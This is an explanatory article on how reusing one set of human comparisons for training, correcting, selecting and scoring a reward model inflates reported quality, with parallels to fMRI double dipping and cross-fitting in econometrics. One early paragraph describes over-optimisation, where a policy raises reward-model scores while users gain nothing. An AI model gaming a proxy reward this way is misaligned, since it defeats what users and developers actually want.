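# Circularity when one dataset both trains and corrects a reward model

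## How a reward model is trained, corrected and scored from the same comparisons

A reward model gives each of a language model's answers a numerical score, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. It learns from comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then use the scores to train the language model, because asking a person to judge every answer it produces during training would be far too expensive. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

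Comparisons are expensive, so a team that has trained a reward model on them often uses them again. It may use them to adjust the model's scores, discard labels that look wrong, choose between versions of the model, or calculate the accuracy it publishes. Some of this reuse is harmless, but some makes the reward model look better than it is, a problem that neuroscientists encountered earlier and call double dipping.

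### From comparisons to scores

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, represent a comparison as a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label of 1 or 0 that records whether the person preferred the first. The labels are noisy because people judge under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions. Reasonable people also disagree, so another person would label some comparisons differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A model can memorize this noise while learning the underlying preference.

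To get from labels to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, its calibration (whether answers it favours with probability 0.7 win about 70% of the time), and the downstream results of using it.

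Training usually starts from an existing language model, to which developers attach a small layer that outputs one number, the score. For each comparison, they compute a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Apart from the size of the network, this is logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to score differences.

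The finished reward model then supplies the learning signal for the policy, which is the field's word for the language model in training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A cheaper way to use the same scores is best-of-N: sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. (An AI judge, a language model prompted or tuned to rate or compare answers in place of a person, can do the scoring as well, and people correct AI judges with human labels too.)

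Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, distinguishes two failures that look alike at this point. In overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does worse on others. In over-optimisation, the policy raises the reward model's scores, even on held-out prompts, while users get nothing better. Circular use of comparisons is an overfitting problem, which new comparisons expose. They may do little against over-optimisation, which arises because the score is only a proxy for what users want.

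### Four jobs for one set of comparisons

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled comparisons. It trains a reward model on them, finds that the model is overconfident, and corrects it by remapping the scores until the predicted preference rates match the observed ones. Correction here also includes removing a known bias and cleaning the labels. The team then selects the best of several versions trained with different settings and for different lengths of time. Finally, it measures how often the model agrees with people and reports 74%. Training, correction, selection and final measurement all need labelled comparisons, and the team has only these 10,000.

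In real pipelines, these jobs can overlap. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes using one reward model for preference learning, evaluation and data filtering. Its developers relabelled about 4 million lower-quality training samples with an ensemble of reward models. They also moved samples into that lower-quality pool when the ensemble's labels contradicted the human ones. Whether this process is circular depends on which comparisons the ensemble had already trained on.

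The four jobs form six pairs, and each pair raises the question of whether using the same data for both jobs makes the reported quality higher than the quality on new data, meaning new prompts, new answers and new labels from the same source. This is well known to happen when training and final measurement share data, and hardly anyone reports training accuracy as a finding. The effect is less obvious for the other five pairs, and in some of them sharing is harmless.

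### The size of the gap

Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explained that a model's error on its own training data is too low because the same data are used to both fit and test the model. Statisticians call this shortfall optimism and have an exact formula for it.

Take $n$ items. Item $i$ has a label $y_i$, which is some true value plus random noise, and the fitted model predicts $\hat{y}_i$. Now imagine a second label $y_i^*$ for the same item, with the same true value and new noise. Expand the squared errors $(y_i^* - \hat{y}_i)^2$ and $(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$. On average the squared terms are the same in both, so only the cross terms can differ. The new label is independent of the prediction, and therefore the product $y_i^*\hat{y}_i$ averages to the product of the two averages. The old label helped to produce the prediction, so $y_i\hat{y}_i$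 averages to something larger, by exactly the covariance of the two. Averaging over the items gives

$$\text{fresh-label error} - \text{training error} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

Each covariance measures how far an item's own label pulled the prediction for that item towards itself. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call these terms "self-influence". If the prediction for item $i$ came from a model trained without label $i$, its term would be zero, which is the idea behind cross-fitting. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, note that the formula needs no assumption about the fitting method, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a straight line.

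For ordinary linear regression with $p$ parameters and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the covariances add up to $\sigma^2 p$, so the gap is $2\sigma^2 p/n$. With 1,000 items, 50 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the gap is 0.10. If the true relation is linear, the training error averages 0.95 and the error on fresh labels averages 1.05. Predicting from the true relation would give an average error of 1.00 on either set of labels. The training error is lower than that because the model has fitted some of the noise in the training labels, which also raises its error on fresh labels, where the noise is different.

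Fresh labels on old inputs are still not quite new data. Rosset and Tibshirani also worked out what new inputs add when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Their formula gives these figures for 1,000 items:

| Parameters | Training error | New labels, same inputs | New labels, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.053 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

With 50 parameters nearly all of the optimism comes from the labels. With 500, the inputs account for a third of it.

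Efron's theorem also covers yes-or-no labels, such as those on comparisons. If the error measure counts wrong predictions, the formula is the same, but $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted winner. For the logarithmic loss that reward models minimise, the theorem gives a gap of $\frac{1}{n}\sum \mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \Delta_i)$, where $\ell_i$ is the label and $\Delta_i$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. The training loss is therefore too low to the extent that each comparison's own label has pushed its two scores apart.

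Efron fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to 100 field-goal attempts by a football player. It misclassified 31 of them, and he estimated that this error rate was too low by only 1.2 percentage points. When the same model was fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, its estimated optimism was 6.6 points. In a simulation with 20 data points per trial, the apparent error averaged 25.4% and the true error 34.2%. These figures do not carry over to a reward model with billions of parameters, whose parameter count is a poor guide to how closely the fit follows each label. The theorem still applies to such a model, but calculating the optimism from it requires measuring the covariances.

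Using a dataset to choose between models is also a way of fitting to it. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares two ways of building a regression with the same expected number of variables. One searches all subsets of variables for the best, and the other, the lasso, shrinks coefficients until some reach zero. The subset search generally produces a far more optimistic training error, because the labels determined which variables were included. A team that uses one set of comparisons to pick the best of many reward models is doing the same kind of search.

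### Worse models, inflated figures and idle corrections

People often say that reuse "causes overfitting" and leave it there, which runs together several kinds of damage with different remedies.

A reward model may get worse if it is trained repeatedly on the same comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes reward models trained for three epochs, or full passes through the data, on two preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. The loss curves indicated that the models had memorised every comparison. Accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked after the first pass, at 65% and 72%, and ended at 63% and 69%. *Command A* reports worse damage, a "catastrophic collapse" on the second pass. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that its 72-billion-parameter reward model did better with a single pass than with longer training. According to Lambert's textbook, one epoch is the most common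 practice.

An accuracy figure can also be badly wrong even when the flaw in the data has made the model only slightly worse, or no worse. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model for research hypotheses. When its training set included pairs whose label followed from other pairs (A beats B and B beats C, so A beats C), training accuracy was near 90% and test accuracy was below 60%. The best model trained without such pairs peaked at about 61.5% on the test. Training accuracy thus overstated performance by some 30 points, far more than the model can have lost from including those pairs. Using a fresh test set corrects an inflated figure, whereas retraining the model is the wrong remedy.

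The most extreme case is a model that reproduces every training label, including the noise. Its training error is zero whether the model is good or bad, so a perfect training score is not evidence for or against it. Patil and colleagues show that its error on fresh labels for the same inputs is twice the noise variance, but that on new inputs the error of a well-behaved model of this kind can approach the noise variance, which is the lowest error any model can achieve.

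A common way to correct a model's estimates is to add a correction term, the average gap between human labels and model predictions on labelled data. This can have no effect if the term is in-sample, meaning computed on the data the model was fitted to. Suppose a model predicts human ratings, has memorised the ratings it trained on, and overrates new answers by half a point. Its predictions match the labels on the training answers, so the correction term is zero and the half-point error remains. Even without memorisation, the in-sample term is zero in any least-squares regression with a constant term, because the training residuals sum to exactly zero. A test on new answers would still show the full error, so the model's performance need not be overstated, but someone might take the zero as proof that the model had no bias to remove.

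### Reusing labels and reusing inputs

In the covariance formula, the problem comes from the labels. Many useful steps don't use them, such as deleting duplicate prompts, measuring the average length of answers and scaling features. This suggests that a team can run such steps on all its data, including test items, and statisticians have long advised the same. In one standard example, keeping the 1,000 most variable predictors before splitting the data is safe, but keeping those that correlate best with the labels is not.

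The second half of that advice is sound, but the first half is too generous. According to *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019), label-free steps can also bias cross-validation (testing on each part of the data in turn after fitting on the rest), sometimes substantially. The test items helped shape the preprocessing, so they are no longer equivalent to new items. The direction of the bias depends on the data, the transformation, the prediction method and the sizes of the training and test sets, and a model may look worse than it is. This result comes from general statistics, and the size of the effect for reward models remains a guess. Reusing labels is the more serious concern because its bias has a known direction. A label that pulls its own prediction towards itself always lowers the apparent error.

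Labels and inputs are also harder to separate when the data are comparisons. Lambert's textbook reports that for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, people ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers yield 36 strongly correlated comparisons about the same prompt, and shuffling them into the dataset as if they were separate items made the reward model overfit. If some of the 36 go into training and the rest into the test set, no label appears in both. But a model that has learned that A beats B and B beats C already has most of what it needs to get A against C right, even if that comparison appears only in the test set.

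## The dispute over double dipping in brain imaging

In 2009 neuroscientists argued publicly about how much harm double dipping had done. They disagreed less about the statistics. Double dipping in brain imaging is a simpler case than a reward model, because it consisted mostly of choosing which measurements to report.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Each image contains 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels, and the scanner records a new image every two or three seconds. Researchers cannot discuss every voxel, so they select those that respond to a condition, such as seeing a face, and report how strongly those voxels respond. They double dip when they use the same scans to select the voxels and to measure the response.

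### How noise becomes an effect

Suppose that no voxel responds to the condition, so every measured response is noise. An analyst expresses each response in units of its standard error and keeps those above 2.33, a level that noise exceeds 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 voxels, about 100 will pass, with an average response of 2.67. The average has to be above 2.33 because every lower response was excluded. In a second scan, the same 100 voxels would average about zero, because the noise that put them above the cut-off would not repeat.

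Now suppose that the voxels really do respond, each with a true strength of 3, and that the cut-off is also 3. The half with positive noise pass, and their average is 3.8. The response is real, but the reported average is 27% too high. So double dipping can either create a false finding or inflate the size of a real effect, and much of the dispute was over which had happened.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used standard methods of analysis to show how circularity distorts results. In one example, volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers kept every voxel in a visual area of the brain that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They divided the scans only after this selection, training a classifier on odd-numbered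 runs and testing it on even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

The researchers separated the training runs from the test runs only after selecting voxels on all of them. The selection had therefore kept voxels whose noise happened to agree between the odd and even runs. When they selected voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance. Accuracy for the task fell to chance, which meant the earlier task result was an artifact of the selection.

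In their other example, they simulated a region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a properly strict test, and then measured the difference between A and B in the voxels they had found. The true difference was zero, but the measured difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would give about 5. The strict test found the right region but also included voxels at its edges whose noise happened to be high during A. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called circularity "the error that beautifies results" because the distortion usually favours the hypothesis that guided the selection.

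To find out how common this was, they read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They judged that 57 of them (42%) contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim might not depend on the circular analysis and they could not measure how large the distortions were. They also did not publish the list of papers at fault, Begley reported in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, so outsiders cannot check the individual verdicts.

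### Correlations above the ceiling

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) started from published correlations that looked too high. For example, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people during a game that made them feel rejected, and reported a correlation of 0.88 between the participants' distress and activity in one brain area. Another group reported a correlation of 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

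Noise in two measurements limits how well they can correlate. If $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures (how well each agrees with itself on a second occasion), then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Vul and colleagues assumed generous reliabilities of 0.8 for a personality questionnaire and 0.7 for a voxel. With those values, the expected correlation would be at most about 0.74 even if brain activity and personality were perfectly related. They collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, many above 0.74, and emailed the researchers to ask how they had calculated the correlations.

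Researchers behind 53 of the articles replied. In 28 cases, they had correlated the personality measure with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues tried this on simulated noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. Averaging the kept voxels raises the correlation further, because it cancels only the part of each voxel's noise that doesn't follow the personality scores.

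They also described a case in which the bias affected only one side of a comparison. Takahashi and colleagues chose one brain area because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and another because its activity did so in women. They reported correlations of 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women for the first area, and 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men for the second. In each area, only the correlation for the sex used to select it was circular, so random data could have produced the whole apparent difference between the sexes.

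### Was the finding false or only too large?

The most direct defence was *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009), whose first author had worked on the rejection study. It argued that the critics had mistaken one step for two. A whole-brain analysis tests every voxel against a threshold strict enough to allow for the number of tests. That test is valid and establishes that a correlation exists. On this view, the published correlation only describes that result. Lieberman and his colleagues accepted that such figures come out too high, but estimated the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest. They also disputed the assumptions behind the ceiling, and simulated studies of typical size to show that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations.

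In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected whole-brain test is sound, but denied that researchers had treated the correlations as mere description. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute, for instance, had written in 2005 that activity in one brain area explained 74% of the variation in a trait, whereas a questionnaire explained 16%. That comparison depends entirely on the size of the correlation. The reply is convincing on this point. The corrected test is still evidence that an effect exists, but the correlation is poor evidence of how large it is.

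The size of the inflation is much less clear. The figure of 0.12 comes from comparing the average circular correlation with the average non-circular one, but these come from different studies of different traits. Vul and colleagues knew of only one like-for-like comparison, in which Poldrack and Mumford reanalysed a dataset without the circularity and a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56. The share of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 66% to 31%, but one reanalysis is not enough to establish how large the inflation typically was.

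The defence also requires researchers to apply the strict threshold correctly, and some had not. Vul and colleagues checked a rule from the rejection study, which accepted any cluster of 10 adjacent voxels that each passed at p < 0.005. The study's researchers had put the chance of a false positive at less than one in a million per voxel. In simulations with the study's scanner settings, pure noise produced such a cluster nearly every time. Vul and colleagues found the same mistake in several other articles but said most of the literature was free of it.

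Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 13 people, a correlation must reach about 0.80 to pass at p < 0.001 in a two-sided test, whereas with 100 people 0.32 is enough. If the true correlation is 0.4, a study of 13 people will either miss it or report at least double its size. A stricter threshold reduces false findings but exaggerates the effects that pass, so passing one does not show that the reported size is accurate. The small sample determines how large the exaggeration is, but the exaggeration arises only because the same data are used to choose the voxels and to estimate the correlation. New scans of the chosen voxels would give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate at any sample size.

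Some statisticians doubted that the problem deserved so much attention. Lazar (2009, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*) described it as a form of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to brain imaging. Nichols and Poline (2009, *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*) thought the argument was overstated and objected that demands for retractions cast suspicion on sound methods. Hanson (2022, *The Failure of Blobology*) complained that "double dipping" was merely a new name for testing on the training set. But people kept making the mistake even though the principle was known, and Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript*) still listed circular analysis among the errors that keep appearing in journals.

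### Separate scans and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to choose the voxels with one set of scans and measure them with another. Researchers often do this with a localiser, a short separate scan used only to find a particular area in each volunteer, such as the one that responds to faces. Friston and colleagues published a critique of localisers in 2006, and Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher answered with a defence in the same journal issue.

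Kriegeskorte and colleagues cited Friston's group for the alternative of testing the whole brain and reporting every location in the same way, which involves no selection, and Saxe's group for the further insight gained by examining a chosen region more closely. Vul and colleagues also presented Saxe's argument that, because brains differ in layout, the same coordinates in two people may fall in areas that do different things, whereas a localiser finds the right area in each person. Hanson sided with Friston's group, arguing that the "face area" has no anatomical landmark and is defined only by what the localiser picks out. He reported that its position differed by 9 or 10 mm between laboratories. Using separate scans to select and measure a region keeps noise in the selection out of the measurement, but it cannot show that the region is a meaningful unit.

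In 2010 five participants in the dispute answered the same fourteen questions for *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, published by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of the size of an effect, but they disagreed about whether a paper should print them. Vul opposed printing them because a number with an unknown bias can only mislead. Nichols would allow it if a valid test had detected the effect and the paper labelled the figure as circular. He noted that the bias shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows, and that research budgets rarely allow every experiment to be done twice. Lindquist also accepted such figures as a supplement to a valid test, but thought that training and testing a classifier on the same data would disqualify any result.

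They also disagreed about what makes data independent. Nichols argued that two scans of the same people are not independent for a claim about people in general, because if those volunteers have unusually strong responses in some area, the second scan will show them again. Vul thought new scans of the same people were enough if the researcher had located the region separately in each person. The panel concluded that separate runs are enough for claims about the people in the study, but that a claim about a wider population requires data from other people.

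### When selection is harmless

Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection on the same data justified whenever the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, and this became the agreed test. A researcher applies it by supposing that the effect does not exist and working out whether the selection would still push the measured result in some direction. Picking the voxels with the largest measured effect clearly would, unlike picking a region from an anatomical atlas.

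Cases between these can be deceptive. Suppose a researcher keeps the voxels that respond strongly to A and B together and then measures the difference between A and B. The sum and the difference look unrelated. Their noise has covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A+\hat B,\;\hat A-\hat B)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)-\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_A}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n_B}$$

where $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are a voxel's average responses, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of measurements behind them, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of a single measurement. (The formula assumes that the noise in different measurements is independent.) With equal numbers the covariance is zero and the selection is harmless. With 100 measurements of A and 25 of B it is $-0.03\sigma^2$. The average for B is noisier, so voxels that pass tend to owe it to lucky noise in B, and A then looks weaker than B even if the two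 are equal.

In this example, giving A four times the weight of B in the selection brings the covariance back to zero. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) formally analyze one such method, the flattened average, for electrical and magnetic brain recordings. In fMRI, noise also persists from one moment to the next, which can leave a small bias even after such an adjustment.

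Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a mistake that is easier to make. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so they divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active and the busy ones less so. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that was quiet partly by chance will probably be less quiet next time. Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest that reviewers ask for a simulation showing that the result does not come from noise and the selection criterion. With a simulation, nobody has to work out the covariance by hand. If the complete procedure, including the selection, finds an effect in random data, the selection is biasing the result.

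### True results that add nothing

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a circularity that does not depend on noise. Network neuroscience studies the brain as a network of connected regions. Rubinov invents a property called "cosmicity", the degree to which a system resembles the universe. Brains have a lot of it, since neurons and galaxies both form vast, nested systems spread out in space. A researcher could compare real brain networks with networks that lack the brain's known structure and find significantly more cosmicity in the real ones. The result would be true but not new, because it follows from known facts about the brain.

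Rubinov calls this a circular analysis of knowledge, as opposed to the circular analysis of noise that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described. He estimates that it affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade. As a remedy, he proposes generating artificial data that match everything already known about the brain but are otherwise as random as possible, then testing whether the real data show more of the new property than the artificial data do.

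Independent data don't help here, because brains will have just as much cosmicity in the next dataset. A reward model could have the same problem. If it agrees with people on 65% of new comparisons, it does well above chance, but it might only be favouring longer answers. To find out, a developer would have to compare it with a rule that always picks the longer answer.

### From voxels to reward models

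Nobody in this dispute measured a reward model, so its lessons apply to reward models only by analogy or through shared mathematics. The arithmetic of selection transfers most directly because it applies to any noisy measurement, including the test accuracy a team uses to pick the best of several reward models.

Splitting the data too late is also a problem for reward models. If a team uses all 10,000 of its comparisons to decide which labels look wrong, and only then divides them into training and test sets, it repeats the mistake of selecting voxels on every run. This is true even if the split itself is done properly, and the published description of the split won't reveal the mistake.

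Kriegeskorte and colleagues also point out that selecting voxels amounts to giving each a weight of 0 or 1, while a classifier can give them weights of any size. This extra freedom makes it easier to fit noise. With 100 voxels and 100 brain images, a linear classifier can separate any two groups of images perfectly, even if the data are random. The last layer of a reward model is also a linear weighting, applied to features that the language model computes. If it has 4,096 features, a common number, then adjusting this layer alone is generally enough to fit any labels on up to 4,096 comparisons, even random ones. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too. By this argument, a reward model has far more freedom to fit noise than a selected brain region, although how much noise it actually fits has to be measured.

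Lieberman's defence does not apply to reward models. It relied on a significance test that could show that an effect existed, whatever its size, and in neuroscience the existence of an effect can be worth publishing. Hardly anyone doubts that a reward model trained on human comparisons does better than chance. Developers want to know whether it agrees with people 71% or 74% of the time, and double dipping distorts this kind of figure.

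The independence test needs restating for the same reason. "Under the null hypothesis" would mean that the labels are random, which is not the case people worry about. The useful version, which comes from Efron's covariance formula, is to check whether the noise in a comparison's own label influenced the score or correction now applied to that comparison.

The harm also differs because a reward model, unlike a brain region, is a fitted function. Choosing voxels badly does not change how they respond, so a second scan can correct the published number. If a reward model learns noise from its labels, that noise affects its scores for answers it has never seen, and the policy may already have trained on those scores before anyone runs a new test.

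## Cross-fitting in double machine learning

Econometricians face a version of this problem that resembles reward modelling more closely than voxel selection does. They fit a flexible model to a dataset, then use its predictions on the same data to estimate something else. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) worked out how to do this safely in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. Their theorems cover any fitted model that meets certain conditions, but the simulations below use economic, medical or artificial data, and none involves a reward model.

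### Estimating one number

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The goal is to estimate how much faster a job fills if it pays more. Comparing well-paid jobs with badly paid ones won't show this, because difficult jobs may both pay more and fill more slowly. The analyst has to remove the influence of everything else about the job, including the text of its description, and nobody knows the right formula for that.

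The partially linear model leaves the formula open:

$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V$$

Here $Y$ is the log of the time a job takes to fill, $D$ is the log of its pay, $X$ is its other features, and $U$ and $V$ are noise. The analyst wants only $\theta$ but must also estimate $g$ and $m$, which are therefore called nuisance functions. A random forest or neural network can learn them.

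The naive approach is to fit $\hat g$, subtract it from the outcome and regress what remains on $D$. This means choosing $\theta$ so that

$$\sum_i \big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i) - \theta D_i\big)\,D_i = 0$$

The alternative is to residualise both variables. The analyst trains one model, $\hat\ell$, to predict the outcome from the features alone and another, $\hat m$, to predict the pay. Then $\theta$ solves

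$$\sum_i \big[(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)) - \theta\,(D_i - \hat m(X_i))\big]\,\big(D_i - \hat m(X_i)\big) = 0$$

In other words, the analyst regresses the errors in predicting the outcome on the errors in predicting the pay. (Econometricians call the expression inside each sum a score, which is unrelated to a reward model's scores.) If all the models are linear regressions, the residualised estimate is exactly the coefficient on $D$ in an ordinary regression that includes the controls.

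### Regularisation bias

Flexible methods use regularisation to avoid fitting noise, usually by pulling their predictions towards something simpler. This biases the predictions, and the bias carries over into the estimate of $\theta$.

Suppose that $\theta = 1$, that $g(X) = m(X) = X$, and that $X$ and $V$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner underfits and recovers only 90% of each function. The naive method leaves $0.1X$ in the outcome. Since $D$ also contains $X$, the regression attributes part of this remainder to $D$, giving an estimate of 1.05. If we residualise both variables, the outcome residual still contains $0.2X$ and the pay residual $0.1X$, so the estimate is $1.02/1.01$, or about 1.01. If the learner improves and recovers 95% of each function, the naive error halves to 0.025, while the residualised error falls to about a quarter, 0.0025.

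This happens because small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on the average of the residualised equation, a property called Neyman orthogonality. In the naive equation, an error $\Delta g(X)$ shifts the average by $-E[\Delta g(X)\,D]$, which is generally not zero when pay depends on the job's features. In the residualised equation, each first-order term multiplies an error that depends only on $X$ by a residual that averages zero at each value of $X$. Only products of two errors remain, and these are very small when both errors are small.

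### Own-observation bias

That argument treats the nuisance errors as fixed before anyone looks at the residuals. If the analyst fits the models on the same jobs, job $i$'s own noise affects its prediction. This is the self-influence in Efron's covariance formula, but here it distorts a later calculation as well as the model's apparent error.

Suppose the outcome model has fitted 20% of each job's deviation from its expected outcome, while the pay model has fitted none. The outcome residuals are then all 20% too small, so a true effect of 1 is estimated as 0.8. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the same explanation for a related method, in which in-sample residuals "might be too small to provide the intended bias correction". The extreme case is a reward model that has memorised its labels, which makes its correction term zero.

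Even a very good learner can cause this problem. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed one that absorbs a share $N^{-(1/2-\epsilon)}$ of each item's deviation, where $N$ is the sample size and $\epsilon$ is small. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the share falls from 2.5% for 10,000 items to 0.4% for a million. But sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$, falls even faster, from 1% to 0.1%. The bias therefore grows from about 2.5 times to 4 times the scale of the sampling error, and more data makes the confidence interval more misleading. In their simulation of such a learner, using the full sample for both steps produced estimates that were clearly too low. Splitting the sample removed the bias without widening the spread of the estimates.

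Splitting works because the model's error no longer depends on the job it is applied to. The troublesome term is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i V_i\,\big(\hat g(X_i) - g(X_i)\big)$$

If $\hat g$ is fitted on other jobs, it can be treated as a fixed function when analysing these $n$ jobs. Since $V_i$ has mean zero given $X_i$, the term also has mean zero. Its variance is of the order of the model's mean squared error, so it shrinks as the model improves.

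Own-observation bias also matters when an estimate is used to choose something. In *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation*, Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues (2024) wanted a rule for choosing which of three letters would best encourage each immigrant in Zurich to apply for citizenship. They sent letters at random to 60% of 5,145 people and used cross-fitted estimates to pick the rule. They then tested it on 1,717 new people, half of whom received the letter the rule chose and half a random one. Cross-fitting kept each person's noise out of the models behind that person's estimate, but the researchers still had to test the rule on people whose data they had not used to choose it.

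### The cross-fitting procedure

For the partially linear model, Ahrens and colleagues give a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Divide the items at random into $K$ folds of about equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and fit both nuisance models on the other $K-1$.
3. Use those models to predict the outcome and the treatment for each item in the fold set aside, and record the residuals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
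5. Pool the residuals from all folds and regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of $\theta$.
6. Compute the standard error from the pooled residuals with the usual formula, as if the nuisance functions were known.

A single split also removes the bias, but it wastes data. If half the items train the models and the other half supply the estimate, the standard error is about 1.4 times what all the items would give. Swapping the halves gives a second, nearly independent estimate, and averaging the two recovers the lost precision. With five folds instead of two, each nuisance model trains on 80% of the data instead of half. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples.

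Cross-fitting resembles cross-validation, and its out-of-fold residuals show how well each nuisance model predicts. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) points out that the two have different purposes. Cross-validation estimates a model's error on new data, while cross-fitting removes a bias from a later estimate, so rules for drawing folds in one do not necessarily apply to the other.

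### Testing each ingredient separately

Ahrens and colleagues ran two simulations, one of which isolates own-observation bias by using an orthogonal equation throughout. The treatment $D$ and the outcome share some noise, so an ordinary regression is biased upwards by about 0.5. The standard remedy is to predict $D$ from instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment, and to use only the predicted part. If the prediction model overfits, its predictions again contain some of the shared noise. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, only six of which carried any signal about $D$, and the true effect was zero. Coverage is the share of the 1,000 repetitions in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

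| First-stage model | Cross-fitted | Average bias | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function (not available in practice) | not needed | −0.008 | 0.077 | 95.7% |
| Linear regression | no | 0.323 | 0.045 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0% |
| Linear regression | yes | −0.033 | 0.173 | 93.8% |
| Boosted trees | yes | −0.020 | 0.108 | 95.9% |

Without cross-fitting, the estimates clustered tightly around the wrong value, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true value. Plain linear regression did almost as badly as boosted trees, because a model with 200 coefficients can fit a lot of the noise in 1,000 observations.

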